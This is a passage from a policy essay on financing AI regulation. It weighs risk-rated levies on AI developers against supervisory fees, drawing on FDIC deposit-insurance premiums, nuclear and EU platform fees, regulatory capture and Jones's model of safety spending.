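Under the flat tax, the safety work costs the developer $200 and saves it nothing, so it won't do the work. Under the risk-rated tax, the work leaves the developer $74.50 better off. It would pay up to $274.50 for the work, which is what the work is worth to society.

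The incentive could be large. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, cutting a levy from 10 percent to 7 would save the company about $1.2 billion a year, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty. But in Gan's racing model, arriving a month earlier could be worth nearly $14 billion. The discount would therefore do more to encourage safety measures that cost money than those that cause delays.

Whether the lower rate reduces harm depends on how accurate the audit is. If the auditor recognises only half of the improvement, the rate falls to $8.50 and the developer gains about $136 before paying for the work, so the $200 investment isn't worthwhile. If the developer can instead earn the $7 rate with $50 of cosmetic changes, it will use 93 units that still do $10 of harm each. Expected harm is then $930, more than under the flat tax. Faivre and Cen raise the same concern about their proposal to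 reduce taxes for companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks, since companies might pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk.

A rebate for safety spending is easier to administer because it requires only receipts. But if the government refunds half of the $200 under the flat tax, the developer still loses $100 by doing the work. A full refund would let it break even but would also pay for safety work that achieved nothing.

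### How banks pay for risk

American banks have paid risk-based premiums for deposit insurance since 1993. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges

premium = rate × (total assets − tangible equity)

Tangible equity is roughly the owners' own money, so the formula charges banks on the assets they fund by borrowing. The rate depends partly on bank examiners' grades. Under the schedule that began in 2023, large banks pay between 2.5 and 42 cents a year per $100 of those assets. A bank with $100 billion of them would pay $25 million at the lowest rate and $420 million at the highest.

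The system has sometimes given banks very little incentive to limit their risk. From 1996 to 2006, more than 90 percent of banks paid nothing, because Congress had barred the FDIC from charging well-rated banks while its fund was above a target. The premium therefore couldn't distinguish among them. The 2008 crisis then caused so many bank failures that the fund was about $21 billion in deficit by the end of 2009. A levy on AI developers would have the same weakness if legislators stopped charging it once it had raised a target amount.

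The largest international banks also face capital surcharges. Regulators score each bank on its size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border business and how hard its services would be to replace, weighting each at 20 percent. Depending on the score, the bank must fund an extra 1 to 3.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets with its owners' money. At 2 percent, a bank with $1 trillion of such assets needs an extra $20 billion. The requirement makes it more expensive to be a bank whose failure would do great damage, although the government doesn't collect the money.

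Some banks reduced the activities in the score just before the end of the year, when regulators measured them. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, proposed using averages over the year instead. Developers would have the same incentive if a charge were based on their chip count on one day. The bank score measures how much damage a failure would do, not how likely the failure is. A similar score for AI developers could be based on capability tests, but their safeguards would still need a separate audit.

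### Does a risk-rated levy replace oversight?

The FDIC can use examiners' grades because examiners already visit the banks. An AI regulator would have to build up inspections first, and an inspector who finds weak security could simply order the company to fix it. Setting the right tax takes more knowledge than ordering a fix. The regulator can order the $200 repair in the example if it knows only that the repair is worth at least $200, but to set the tax it has to put a dollar figure on the danger before and after the repair.

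Grading developers would make this easier. Auditors could sort them into five groups, as bank examiners do with banks, and the law could set a levy rate for each group. Auditors would only need to rank developers correctly, but legislators would still have to choose the rates without knowing the true harm.

The levy adds most to oversight when a developer knows cheaper ways to reduce risk than the inspector does, which is Masur and Posner's argument for taxes. It also gives the developer a reason to do better than the legal minimum. But a developer can pay the highest rate and continue training, so the levy can't replace the power to stop a training run that might end in catastrophe.

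In the United States, the levy might be easier to pass than the oversight. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can approve tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need 60 votes in the Senate. But reconciliation rules exclude measures that are mainly non-budgetary, so a risk-rated levy could pass without the audits it needs.

### Fees that pay for supervision

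A supervisory fee requires much less information because it only has to cover the regulator's costs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses. It charges roughly $300 an hour for reviews and inspections of particular plants, and then divides the remaining cost of supervising power reactors:

annual fee = (cost of supervising reactors − hourly fees) ÷ number of reactors

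In recent years the annual fee has been a little over $5 million per reactor. Plants with more problems pay more in hourly charges because inspectors spend longer there. The hourly charge also makes new designs expensive to approve, and in 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for applicants with advanced reactors.

This approach would cost frontier developers very little. Faivre and Cen report that the US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, requested $73 million for its AI work in the 2027 fiscal year. Split equally among the five leading developers, that would be $14.6 million each, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in three hours.

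The EU charges very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for supervision under its Digital Services Act. The Commission divides its costs mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual profit. The first round of fees totaled about €45 million. In September 2025, an EU court annulled the bills sent to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct the mistake and didn't reject the fee itself.

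The profit cap would be a serious flaw in a fee for AI developers, because an unprofitable developer would owe nothing however much supervision it needed. Capping the fee at 0.05 percent of compute spending instead would avoid this. Anthropic would then pay at most about $20 million a year, enough to cover its share of NIST's request.

The American tobacco fee, which Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent, had a different gap because the law charged makers of listed products, such as cigarettes and cigars, but left out e-cigarettes. For years, makers of the listed products paid for a regulator that also had to supervise e-cigarettes. A fee on companies that train large models could similarly miss companies that turn other people's models into dangerous agents.

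Most AI laws have not followed these examples. Faivre and Cen write that existing and proposed AI laws assume a capacity for oversight that they don't fund. SB 53 sets penalties for developers but charges no supervisory fee, and the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no equivalent of the fee on platforms. New York is the most likely exception, because the RAISE Act's new office belongs to the state's financial regulator, which already bills banks and insurers for their supervision. The regulator may be able to bill large AI developers too, although the terms are unclear.

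### Will the regulator depend on the companies that pay it?

The US Office of Thrift Supervision shows how fees can weaken a regulator. It relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and those banks could switch regulators by changing their charters. US Senate investigators found in 2011 that Washington Mutual alone had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. If only five frontier developers paid equal fees, each would supply 20 percent of their regulator's fee revenue.

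Much of this danger comes from letting companies choose their regulator, so it applies more to Ball's competing private certifiers than to a compulsory fee. The nuclear commission is better protected because Congress sets its budget and the fees repay the Treasury. A company can't punish an inspector by taking its money elsewhere, though it can still lobby Congress to cut the budget. Faivre and Cen warn that an AI tax might pass only in a weakened form, because AI companies have money and expertise while the people the tax would help are scattered.

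A regulator shouldn't depend on a risk-rated levy for its budget either. In the earlier example, the developer's safety work reduces the tax from $900 to $651, so a regulator funded by that tax would lose 28 percent of its budget. It would also have a financial reason to give bad grades. Funding the regulator with a fixed fee and sending the risk-rated tax to the Treasury avoids both problems.

The Sanders bill would create a much larger conflict of interest. Payments to residents would depend on the value of AI companies' stock, so a safety decision that lowered that value by 10 percent would eventually cut each resident's payment by 10 percent. Directors would have to put public safety ahead of profit, but the politicians who nominate the commissioners would hear from voters whose payments had shrunk.

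### Spending the money on safety research

Jones proposes using the revenue to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much safety spending is justified, counting only people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

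How much to spend also depends on whether the money works. Jones derives the condition

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, δ is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend nearly 1.8 percent of GDP a year.

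In his main numerical example, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP, or 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large. The example assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of this reduction. Nobody has measured either figure. If the risk is low and research does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero.

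A GPU tax could not raise 1 percent of American GDP, which is about $290 billion at Jones's figure of $85,000 per person. To raise that much, a 10 percent levy would need $2.9 trillion of taxable spending a year, more than 70 times what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure. Even so, the levy would collect roughly $4 billion a year from Anthropic alone, which could fund a great deal of safety research.

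Jones's model also doesn't determine who should pay. By Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning, a broad consumption tax would be a less wasteful way to raise money than a GPU tax, unless the GPU tax also discouraged dangerous training. In the two-group example, the best flat tax produced a net gain of only $5 by discouraging training, but it also raises $190. If spending that $190 on safety research reduced the harm from each unit by 30 percent, expected harm would fall from $990 to $693, a saving of $297. The research would be worth its cost if it reduced harm by more than about 19 percent.

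Developers would still have to use the results. A company caught in what Jones calls a prisoner's dilemma may not do slow safety research itself, but it could adopt a publicly funded method if using it took little time.
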